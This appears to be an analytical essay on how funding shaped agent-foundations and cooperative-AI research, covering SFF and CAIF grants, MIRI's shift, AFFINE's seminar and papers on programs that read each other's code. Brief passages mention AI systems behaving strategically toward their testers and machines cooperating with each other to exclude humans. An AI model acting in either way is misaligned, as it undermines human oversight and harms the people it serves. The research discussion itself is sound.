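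*Proof-Producing Reflection*, one of the papers in Open Philanthropy's 2016 review, dealt with one case of this, an agent that must prove its successor safe. Such an agent needs the general principle that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same logic, the agent cannot prove this principle because of Löb's theorem, the same theorem that makes two FairBots cooperate. A system that could prove the principle for every statement would be able to prove every statement, including false ones. The agent therefore cannot trust even a copy of itself in this way. Tiling researchers look for conditions under which some other form of trust is possible.

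Demski describes the wider question as when one intelligence can trust another. It covers whether people should trust an AI system and whether AI systems should trust each other. This is close to cooperative AI, but the funding call that CAIF and its partners opened in June 2026 excludes purely conceptual work.

Demski had also lost patience with MIRI's secrecy. Unlike Soares, he had the impression that it slowed research considerably by reducing the feedback researchers got. He also found it hard to see how secret work would affect the world. People at MIRI had assumed that something would happen if they made a good enough discovery, but he never knew what. He accepted that some work on dangerous capabilities should stay private, but planned to publish more and to open some of his research calls to the public, which would also give donors more to judge him by.

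In 2026 he was still doing research and mentoring at a seminar on alignment theory. It is unclear who employs him now or provides most of his income. This is also unclear for Scott Garrabrant, who led the work on logical induction and Cartesian frames, and for most of the team's other former members.

### Small grants through SFF

Supporters set up the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE), which applied to SFF on behalf of several former MIRI researchers. It received less than hoped, so individuals still expected to apply for funding separately.

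The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists two grants from Jaan Tallinn to AFFINE, $165,000 for technical research and $79,000 for algorithm design. Ashgro, a fiscal sponsor, was to receive both. In 2026 the fund listed another $203,000 for AFFINE's technical research, through the Beacon Institute for Global Catastrophic Risk. The three grants total $447,000, and some of the money may have gone to people who had worked at MIRI.

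Other researchers received their own SFF grants. SFF does not sort its grants by line of research, so the table below is a selection of those that seem closest to agent foundations. Amounts are in thousands of dollars and exclude matching pledges.

| Recipient | 2021–2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Critch, University of California, Berkeley | 898 | – | – | – |
| Orthogonal | 55 | – | – | – |
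| Eisenstat Research Program | – | 103 | 593 | 500 |
| AFFINE | – | – | 244 | 203 |
| Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL) | – | – | 140 | – |
| James Payor | – | – | 202 | 207 |
| John Wentworth | – | – | 258 | – |
| David Lorell | – | – | 230 | – |
| Dovetail | – | – | – | 1,019 |
| Total | 953 | 103 | 1,667 | 1,929 |

The total is about $4.65 million, more than the $3.7 million in grants that CAIF had published by July 2025. But the selection involves some guesswork. Critch's interests include logical uncertainty and programs that read each other's code, but also arms races between countries and companies. Payor's 2026 grant is for the foundations of formal verification (proving that software behaves as intended), not all of which is research on agency. Without Dovetail, the 2026 total would fall by more than half, to $910,000.

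Critch's 2021 grant of $898,000 was larger than most later grants to individuals in the table. He had set up SFF with Tallinn's support and helped develop its method of choosing grants, so the funder knew him unusually well.

Funding was scarce for the researchers who left MIRI in June 2024. SFF's grants in the table totaled only $103,000 that year, then rose to $1.67 million in 2025. The three 2025 grants to named individuals average $230,000. If one researcher costs about that much per year, the 2026 grants would fund about eight researchers for a year. That is enough to keep a small field going, but each person or group is funded separately and has to apply again when the money runs out.

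MIRI also became a fiscal sponsor for some of this work. It was to receive half of the Eisenstat programme's 2025 grant, with the other half going to Ashgro, and all of the programme's 2026 grant. The programme's connection to MIRI suggests that it grew out of the former team. If so, MIRI later agreed to sponsor part of the team after declining to sponsor all of it.

### Who chose the grants

Bourgon and Soares, two of MIRI's leaders, were among the twelve people who evaluated applications for SFF in 2025. Six evaluators, including Bourgon and Soares, were in the Main Track, three were in a track on freedom, and three were in a track on fairness. Evaluators could also recommend money for applications outside their own track. SFF added a simulated evaluator whose opinion was the average of the twelve evaluators' opinions.

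The Survival and Flourishing Fund published how much each track recommended. These are the amounts for some of the applicants, in thousands of dollars:

| Applicant | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Simulated average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenstat Research Program | 251 | 195 | 0 | 147 |
| AFFINE, technical research | 43 | 97 | 0 | 25 |
| AFFINE, algorithm design | 0 | 64 | 0 | 15 |
| CORAL | 47 | 71 | 0 | 22 |
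| James Payor | 105 | 34 | 0 | 63 |
| John Wentworth | 108 | 120 | 0 | 30 |

The Main Track was the largest supporter of Eisenstat and Payor, so at least one of its six members thought well of some theoretical research. Bourgon or Soares may have, since someone could lose hope in agent foundations as a programme for MIRI and still think a particular researcher deserved a grant. But SFF did not publish individual scores, and the support may have come entirely from the other four members.

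The Freedom Track had half as many members as the Main Track but recommended $161,000 for AFFINE, compared with the Main Track's $43,000. One Freedom Track member was Zvi Mowshowitz, whose guide for donors, *The Big Nonprofits Post*, has a separate heading for mathematics, decision theory and agent foundations. Fewer Main Track members favored AFFINE than Eisenstat, but SFF's procedure lets an application get funding with only a few strong supporters, which appears to have helped AFFINE. The Fairness Track recommended no money for any of the six applications.

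Tallinn funded all the grants in the table through 2025. Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, joined him as a funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) 2026 round. According to SFF, Moskovitz was to provide about $1.8 million of the $1.93 million for these recipients that year, including $1 million for Dovetail.

Ten years earlier, Open Philanthropy had declined to make a large grant to MIRI, mainly because it doubted the value of agent foundations. By 2026 Moskovitz, whose fortune was behind Open Philanthropy, the largest sceptical funder, was paying for a considerable amount of this work. He made his 2026 gifts through another organisation's process, so they do not show that Open Philanthropy's staff had changed their minds. The gifts were small beside the $63.6 million that SFF expected to distribute in that round.

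### A month of whiteboards

In 2026 AFFINE held a month-long seminar in the Czech Republic for thirty people, most with some scientific or technical training. The mentors included Demski, Vanessa Kosoy (who had developed infra-Bayesianism) and Vojta Kovařík (who had worked with Vincent Conitzer on games in which one player can simulate the other). Some people thus still moved between agent foundations and cooperative AI, though the two fields had largely separate funders.

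AFFINE organised the seminar around a complaint that funders and training programmes reward results outsiders can recognise within a few months, even though researchers do not yet know how to state the central problems of alignment. A newcomer who needs such results has to accept someone else's statement of the problem and work on a small part of it. AFFINE thinks this draws people who could do basic theoretical work into easier and less important research.

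AFFINE's organisers expect AI to make the imbalance worse. AI systems are improving quickly at mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. The organisers expect slower progress at deciding which questions to ask, because good questions are harder to reward. If so, researchers will soon be able to hand many well-defined problems to AI, but too few people will be able to define them. The organisers also warn that people find it hard to judge intellectual work they could not do themselves, and so could not safely leave all of alignment to AI.

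The seminar followed this theory. Mentors gave talks and workshops, but the participants did much of the teaching. They used an app to list topics they could explain, and others could request a session. AFFINE chose this format partly because good mentors are scarce and partly because people often understand a subject better after explaining it.

The organisers first told participants that nobody would judge them on their output, but participants assumed that the organisers secretly wanted something and tried to work out what it was. The organisers eventually told them directly that they wanted ambitious theory, not experiments or anything on which anyone could make much progress in a month. After that, by the organisers' account, people spent more time at whiteboards and less time reading or writing papers.

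A month after the seminar, participants gave it an average of 9.1 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend it, and 8.6 for its effect on their understanding of alignment. They were still in touch with about seven other participants each. These figures are good evidence that the seminar created friendships and enthusiasm, but little evidence of whether anyone will produce better theory. AFFINE told readers not to give them much weight.

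If, as AFFINE argues, quick, recognisable results are a bad sign, funders cannot use them to identify promising theorists. Yudkowsky's 2016 defence of MIRI raised the same problem. AFFINE aimed to free people to think without worrying about output, which it admits it cannot measure. Long fellowships for a few carefully chosen people might be a reasonable response, but the choice would depend heavily on the selector's judgement.

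A few participants worked on AI governance or public communication. The organisers first saw their presence as a flaw in a theory seminar, but changed their minds when these participants said the seminar had been more useful to them than governance events. AFFINE now plans to invite such people deliberately. MIRI had separated its theorists from its policy work two years earlier, but AFFINE found that some people in policy wanted to hear from theorists.

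In a later funding appeal, AFFINE said its second seminar would take place in January. It also wants to run a longer fellowship and eventually build a permanent centre that could help start new research organisations. It has discussed working with the organisers of the PIBBSS training programme.

These plans are ambitious for an organisation with so little money. The appeal was partly meant to pay its three main organisers, Mateusz Bagiński, Julia Persson and Noa Hölzer, the minimum wage for two months while they planned the seminar and raised money for it. SFF had awarded AFFINE $203,000 that year, but for technical research, so AFFINE may not have been able to spend it on the seminar. It is unclear who paid for the first seminar.

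### Money for alignment theory in general

Other organisations, such as PIBBSS (now called Principles of Intelligence), support theoretical work on alignment without concentrating on agent foundations. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $288,000 in ordinary grants to PIBBSS between 2023 and 2026, and up to $1.48 million more in matching pledges from 2025 and 2026. This was general support for an organisation with wide interests, so only part of it, of unknown size, went to agent foundations.

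The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) is harder to assess. In *July 2021*, Bergal, Habryka and colleagues (2021) reported grants of $982,469 to 18 recipients, or about $55,000 each. That could pay for several months of one person's research, and the fund had recently begun to accept applications at any time instead of in rounds, which helps people who suddenly lose a job. But the average does not show how much went to agent foundations. Tallinn also gave the LTFF about $2.8 million through SFF between 2021 and 2023, so adding the fund's grants to his gifts would count some money twice.

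The UK AI Security Institute and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) are possible public funders of alignment theory, but it is unclear how much either has spent on agent foundations. The $4.65 million from SFF is therefore not a reliable total for the field's income, especially since researchers such as Demski also received private donations.

Sequent, a much larger nonprofit announced in June 2026, may become a new employer for some theorists. It intends to support several theoretical and experimental approaches to aligning artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It appears to have changed its name, since another version of its announcement calls it Resolution. Its founders worry that companies may build superintelligence within a few years, and that AI companies' current experiments will not give anyone good reason for confidence before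 they train it.

Sequent accepts that all of its approaches could fail, and hopes that success in any one of them would make a good outcome more likely. For example, if it tried five independent approaches, each with a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 41%. The chance would be lower if the approaches depended on the same mistaken assumption. MIRI's leaders had put most of their effort into one programme at a time, so they had to start again when they lost faith in it.

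Sequent also plans to invest heavily in using AI to do research. It argues that theory makes this easier by giving researchers better ways to decide which directions are worth pursuing. AFFINE is more doubtful that AI can help with research before people have stated the problem properly. This disagreement affects hiring, since Sequent's approach favours people who can turn theoretical ideas into tasks for AI systems, while AFFINE wants to give people time to question the ideas. Agent foundations could be one of the approaches that Sequent supports, but Sequent has not said how much of its budget will go to the theory of agents, so for now its funding counts only as funding for alignment theory in general.

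## Whether funding choices caused the split

Funders could have caused the split between agent foundations and cooperative AI by favoring one of them. The two lines of research may also have differed from the start, universities and companies may have found it easier to hire for one, or researchers may have changed their minds about what was worth doing. These explanations could all be partly true, but each implies a different order of events and different decision-makers.

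| Possible cause | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Funders preferred one line | A funder weighs both lines, and the research moves after the money does |
| The lines had different questions and methods | The differences are older than the large grants and disappear where the questions coincide |
| Universities and companies could judge and employ one line more easily | One line gets salaries and conference papers without donors, and so do any parts of the other that look like ordinary academic problems |
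| Researchers and their leaders changed their minds | Programmes shrink while money is available, and their leaders give reasons of their own |

### Dates and decisions

Funders' preferences are a poor explanation for why the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) moved away from agent foundations. Open Philanthropy doubted the value of agent foundations, yet its annual support for MIRI increased almost ninefold between 2016 and 2020. MIRI's leaders turned to other research in 2017, while the institute's income was rising, and did not expand the theory group after receiving large cryptocurrency gifts in 2021. They parted with the group in 2024, although they could have sponsored it with other people's donations. They said their main reasons were slow progress and the belief that very capable AI was close.

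Open Philanthropy's sceptical review might have changed the minds of MIRI's leaders, since MIRI announced its new strategy eight months after the 2016 grant. But Soares had publicly disagreed with the reviewers, and nobody at MIRI seems to have said that the review had an effect.

Donors did make one choice that mattered when they gave MIRI general support. A large grant restricted to agent foundations would have obliged MIRI to keep paying theorists or give up the money. General support left the decision to MIRI's leaders, who lost hope in the work.

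The Center for Emerging Risk Research (CERR), now called Macroscopic Ventures, committed $15 million to cooperative AI in May 2021, after the research had begun. DeepMind had published its experiments with apple-gathering and wolf-pack games in 2017, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) had published its agenda on conflict in early 2020, and the paper that named the field had followed that December. Agent foundations and cooperative AI researchers already had different employers by the time of CERR's commitment, so CERR cannot have caused the split, though it could have widened it.

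Agent foundations and cooperative AI are separate partly because they ask different questions. MIRI's work on the distant digits of π has no counterpart in cooperative AI, and nobody at MIRI was training neural networks to share a river. But both fields study programs that read each other's code, and copies of one program that must choose without contact, so different questions can't explain the gap in those areas. There the fields differ mostly in purpose. In his Future of Life Institute profile, Vincent Conitzer worries that AI systems that stubbornly pursue their own objectives will repeat familiar tragedies of game theory. He adds that people can design AI agents to be fundamentally unlike human strategists, an approach he thinks is often overlooked. On this view, decision theory is a tool for cooperation, whereas MIRI studied it as part of finding out what a rational agent is.

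Differences in employers explain the split better than funding choices do. DeepMind paid for cooperation research without any donor, and Conitzer was a full professor at Duke long before CERR existed. MIRI's theorists had no comparable employer when MIRI lost interest in their work. However, Andrew Critch's list of the field includes some agent foundations research done at universities.

### Critch's scores

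No funder compared agent foundations with cooperative AI in its published reasons for grants to MIRI, the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) or Conitzer's lab. Open Philanthropy compared agent foundations with practical safety research on machine learning. CERR gave almost no reasons, and CAIF compares projects only within its own field. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) comes closest to comparing the two in practice, because its recommenders rate every applicant on the same scale, but it does not publish their individual scores.

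Critch, a researcher who helped create SFF, compared and scored ten research areas in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020). It was published in November, a month before Dafoe and colleagues completed their paper, so cooperative AI was not on the list under that name. The nearest area was multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn by trial and error while interacting.

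| Out of 10 | Agent foundations | Multi-agent reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness in preventing human extinction or something as bad | 3 | 2 |
| Educational value for people thinking about such risks | 8 | 6 |
| Neglect in 2015 | 9 | 5 |
| Neglect in 2020 | 8 | 4 |
| Expected neglect in 2030 | 7 | 0 |

Critch called the scores entirely subjective. He gave agent foundations the highest educational value of the ten areas because he thought it was the most useful for questioning faulty assumptions. He was less sure that it would help directly, since a better understanding of agents could also help someone build a powerful system with bad aims or help advertisers control public opinion. He advised applying its results to areas such as fairness and accountability.

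He also cared about foundations because rough knowledge of how AI agents behave is not enough to be confident that a very large number of operations will all be safe. If society performs an operation with AI agents a million times, and any one of those operations could end in disaster, one has to be about 99.99994% sure that each is safe to be even 55% sure that all of them are. This is because 0.9999994 multiplied by itself a million times is about 0.55.

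Critch expected companies to use multi-agent learning mainly to deploy fleets of machines that interact quickly, which might endanger people. He saw the most promise in projects where separately trained agents learn to cooperate in a competitive task, because these might prevent destructive conflicts. But he worried that the same skills would let machines cooperate with each other and exclude humans. He predicted that the area would not stay neglected, because it is useful for training more capable programs.

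On these scores, a funder who shared Critch's opinions would have slightly preferred agent foundations, mainly because so few people worked on it. Critch was not a neutral judge, since he had been a research fellow at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, had founded the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which gave MIRI $300,000 in 2020, and had designed SFF's system for choosing grants. He still gave both areas low scores for direct helpfulness, far below the 8 he gave accountability in machine learning.

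Critch estimated that about half of the world's progress in agent foundations happened at MIRI, and he found most of the best recent examples at MIRI, in Conitzer's group at Duke, and in Joseph Halpern's group at Cornell. CERR and CAIF later gave Conitzer's and Halpern's groups about $3.62 million, a fifth of the $18 million that CERR committed to cooperative AI in 2021. By Critch's classification, a funder of cooperative AI therefore became one of the larger funders of agent foundations, and it chose to fund the part that university computer scientists were doing.

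### The same problem in two papers

Two papers about programs that read each other's code show how the two lines of research can differ even when they work on the same problem. Barasz and colleagues, whose project began at a MIRI workshop in 2013, wanted programs that cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma without being identical. They considered letting each program run the other to see what it would do, but two such programs would keep running each other forever. They instead developed FairBot, which uses mathematical proof.

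*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) took up an option that MIRI's workshop group had set aside, which was to simulate the opponent. It may be impossible to prove anything about an opponent that is a large neural network, but a program can run the network without understanding it. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld had already found a way to keep two programs from simulating each other forever. His program cooperates without running the opponent with some small probability ε, and otherwise runs the opponent and copies what it does. If ε is 10%, two of these programs finish after nine simulations on average, and both cooperate. In the version of the game that Critch used, mutual cooperation is worth 2 points to each program. An opponent that always defects gets 3 points in the 10% of cases where Oesterheld's program cooperates without running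 it and 1 point otherwise, so it averages only 1.2 points.

The trick breaks down with three players. If each program simulates both of the others nine times out of ten, every simulation starts 1.8 new ones on average, and the tenth generation contains about 357. Simulating only one opponent, picked at random, avoids this growth but can hide who defected first. In one of the paper's examples, two players can each either give everyone 3 points or take 8 for themselves, and the third can only move 3 points from one of them to the other. If everyone cooperates, each gets 6. A player who defects alone gets 11, but if the second player then defects too and the third moves points away from the original defector, that defector ends up with 5. This threat can keep everyone cooperating. But a third player who simulates just one of the others and sees it defect can't tell whether it defected first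 or was punishing the other.

Cooper and her colleagues solve this by having each program first draw a random number of imaginary rounds. A program in round one acts immediately. In a later round, it simulates everyone in all the earlier rounds to see who defected first. If the programs share a source of random numbers, they can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player more than the minimum the others could force on it. Otherwise, they can sustain many such outcomes but not all.

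Both papers prove theorems about idealised programs, and both went to AAAI, a leading AI conference. According to the references in Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), the MIRI group presented a version of its paper at an AAAI workshop in 2014. Cooper and colleagues published theirs in the main proceedings in April 2025. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published Critch's version of the FairBot theorem in 2019, so at least this part of agent foundations could satisfy academic reviewers.

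The MIRI paper acknowledges partial support from the US National Science Foundation for one of its authors. Cooper and her colleagues thank CAIF, Polaris Ventures (CERR's name from 2022), Jaan Tallinn's donor-advised fund and a fellowship from the Future of Life Institute. Tallinn was also the main donor behind SFF's grants to MIRI. He therefore supported people on both sides, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that all funders chose between them.

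The stated applications have also diverged. Barasz and colleagues took inspiration from philosophical alternatives to causal and evidential decision theory. Cooper and colleagues mention software-enforced contracts and language models that follow written prompts as if the prompts were programs. A funder interested in today's AI agents can see the second paper's relevance from its introduction.

In a 2022 note, Oesterheld asks whether the two kinds of program can cooperate with each other. The logic behind FairBot suggests that they can. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the simulating program will cooperate, and the simulating program cooperates if running FairBot shows that FairBot does. So if there is a proof that FairBot cooperates, FairBot can prove that its opponent does too, and will cooperate. By Löb's theorem, this implies that FairBot cooperates, provided that both programs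 have enough time to finish.

### People who changed sides

Cooper began her paper at CLR, whose *Team* page lists her as a summer research fellow in 2020. By 2024 she was at Carnegie Mellon. Oesterheld worked at CLR from 2016 to 2018 and later became assistant director of Conitzer's Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL). According to the MATS training programme's profile *Caspar Oesterheld*, he has finished his doctorate and joined Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and his interests include agent foundations. He left his job at CLR before CERR was founded in 2019, so CERR's money cannot explain why he became interested in these problems, though it probably helped to give him a lab to work in.

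Vojta Kovařík worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and then was a postdoc at the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL). According to the *About* page of his current project, Understanding the Limitations of AI Oversight, he is now at two universities in Prague and studies how an AI system might behave strategically towards the people testing it. Effective Ventures, a charity associated with effective altruism, funds the project. Kovařík was also a mentor at the 2026 seminar of the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE), so he kept his connection to agent foundations after leaving FOCAL.

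Jesse Clifton moved less far between the two fields. He brought decision theory into CLR's agenda but does not appear to have worked at an agent foundations institute. On an older team page, CLR describes him as its executive director and a doctoral student in statistics whose main interest was using game theory and machine learning to help AI systems cooperate. He is now a trustee of both CLR and CAIF, and has worked as a grantmaker at Macroscopic Ventures.

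At MIRI, Andrew Critch studied games between programs that can read each other's code. In 2017, four years before cooperative AI had its own funder, he became a research scientist at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, where he has continued this work.

These five people show that researchers could cross, but not how often they did, since the list leaves out those who tried and failed. Most also had a background that universities recognise, such as a doctorate in mathematics or research in statistics and computer science. Many of the routes passed through CLR, which treated decision theory as part of the study of conflict.

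People also moved between research and funding. Lewis Hammond, CAIF's research director, was a CLR summer fellow in 2021. Jonas Vollmer co-founded CLR in 2013 and left in 2020 to run Effective Altruism Funds, which includes the Long-Term Future Fund, one of MIRI's donors. CLR says he later co-founded and co-led Macroscopic Ventures. Vollmer's career is further evidence that CERR came to cooperative AI through CLR's concern about conflict, rather than by comparing the field with agent foundations.

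### Cooperative AI without CERR's money

If CERR had never become rich, DeepMind's experiments and the 2020 paper would still exist, because both predate its wealth. CLR would probably have continued too, since it had individual donors and received $1,218,000 from Tallinn through SFF in 2021.

CAIF got almost all its money from CERR and would almost certainly not have existed in its present form without that funding. Another donor might have paid for CAIF, since Allan Dafoe and his colleagues had a well-known paper and influential supporters, but nobody else is known to have offered.

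FOCAL is a mixed case. Conitzer would have kept working on game theory at Duke, where Critch already counted his group among the leaders in agent foundations. But the lab at Carnegie Mellon depended on the $3.5 million from CERR and CAIF. When the Cooperative AI Foundation reported these gifts in its *Announcements*, it also invited applications for a postdoctoral post and for doctoral study at the lab. Without the money there would have been fewer such places, and Kovařík and Cooper might have worked on something else.

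By 2026 other money was available. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* lists three publications that inspired the joint funding call, one each from Google DeepMind, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency and the foundation itself. Two of the partners had therefore reached the subject through their own work and might have funded research on groups of AI agents anyway. They would have started later and probably funded less theory, because the call excludes purely conceptual proposals. CERR's clearest contribution was funding university research on cooperation in the five years before the call, including some theory that the later funders would have rejected.

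### Agent foundations with $1.5 million a year

In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, or $3 million in total. It instead gave MIRI $500,000 that August and a grant worth $1.25 million a year from October 2017. If MIRI spent the second grant evenly, it had about $1.54 million from Open Philanthropy over the two years from August 2016. That is roughly $1.46 million less than the larger grant would have provided, assuming Open Philanthropy would not have given more early in any case.

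The larger grant would have paid for four to six more full-time researchers, which implies a cost of $250,000 to $375,000 each per year. At that rate, $1.46 million pays for four to six years of one person's work, a significant loss for a field in which a handful of people did half of the research.

But money was probably not the main limit on hiring. MIRI ended 2016 with $3.1 million in net assets, enough to pay several new theorists immediately, and had $7.65 million a year later. According to Soares, the work needed unusual mathematicians, and a grant cannot produce them quickly. The money would also have come as general support, and MIRI's leaders were already turning to other research in April 2017, eight months into the imagined grant, so some of the new staff might have ended up writing software.

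Four more theorists might have made enough progress to keep the leaders' confidence, but there is no way to check this from the evidence. The refusal may also have done more harm by discouraging other donors than through the lost income, because Open Philanthropy published its doubts. MIRI's income more than doubled the next year, so any such effect on the institute was small, but theorists looking for money on their own may have had a harder time.

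CERR's gifts probably changed more than Open Philanthropy's refusal did. The gifts created posts and a grantmaker, whereas the $1.46 million Open Philanthropy withheld would have gone to an institute that had savings and was about to change direction.

### Work that outsiders can judge

Funding can also shape research more subtly, without any funder comparing the two lines. AFFINE says the demand for quick, recognisable results draws newcomers away from the most basic questions. It says researchers borrow the language of established sciences for whatever fits it and steadily solve problems that already have a mathematical form, while new ways of stating problems appear very slowly.

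A student with a six-month grant can show that a new learning method earns more points than LOLA in a repeated game, but cannot promise to find the right definition of when one agent should trust another. If funders ask for progress reports on both kinds of research, sensible students will choose to work on learning methods.

Several funding decisions fit this argument. Open Philanthropy increased its support for MIRI in 2017 mainly because one admired machine learning researcher praised logical induction. CERR and CAIF paid for decision theory when a professor presented it as game theory and published it at AI conferences. The 2026 call favours experiments in realistic environments.

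MIRI's finances are the best evidence against this explanation. Its income peaked in 2021, more than two years after it had stopped publishing most of its results. Open Philanthropy published no technical review with its 2019 and 2020 grants. These donors seem to have trusted MIRI's people and record, since they cannot have been rewarding research they could easily judge. An unknown theorist would find that trust much harder to earn, so the pressure AFFINE describes is probably strongest on newcomers, the group AFFINE worries about most.

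Donors who cannot assess research need someone else to check it. AFFINE warns about judging intellectual work that one could not do oneself, and this applies to most donors. Without outside checks, they have to rely on the researchers' confidence, on friends or on reputation. Checks can also find real faults, as in 2016, when a reviewer's doubts led MIRI to clarify the proofs in one of its papers.

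Review can be useful without being very accurate. Suppose there are 100 theoretical research projects, of which 10 are valuable. Reviewers approve 60% of the valuable ones and 20% of the rest, so they approve 6 valuable projects and 18 others. A quarter of the approved projects are valuable, compared with a tenth if a donor picked at random. The other 4 valuable projects get no funding.

The disagreement is about those percentages. If Yudkowsky was right that reviewers would be unimpressed by MIRI's work whether it succeeded or failed, they would approve 20% of each kind, and the donor would learn nothing from the review. AFFINE's position can be even more pessimistic. If the deepest work is also the hardest to recognise, reviewers might approve only 10% of the valuable projects and 20% of the others. They would then approve 1 valuable project and 18 others, about half the success rate of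 picking at random.

The history of FairBot suggests that outsiders can recognise good theory given enough time. Researchers with no connection to the 2013 workshop were still building on its result more than ten years later. A funder who judged the work after twelve months would have seen a workshop paper about hypothetical programs. But theorists need salaries now, and donors can hardly wait ten years to decide what to fund.

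Oesterheld is now at Redwood, where he is trying, partly with Anthropic, to improve how AI models reason about questions whose answers nobody can verify and where argument is the best way to make progress. If he succeeds, a donor could get a competent criticism of an unusual theory in an afternoon. But AFFINE doubts that AI systems will follow the philosophical details that matter most in this research.
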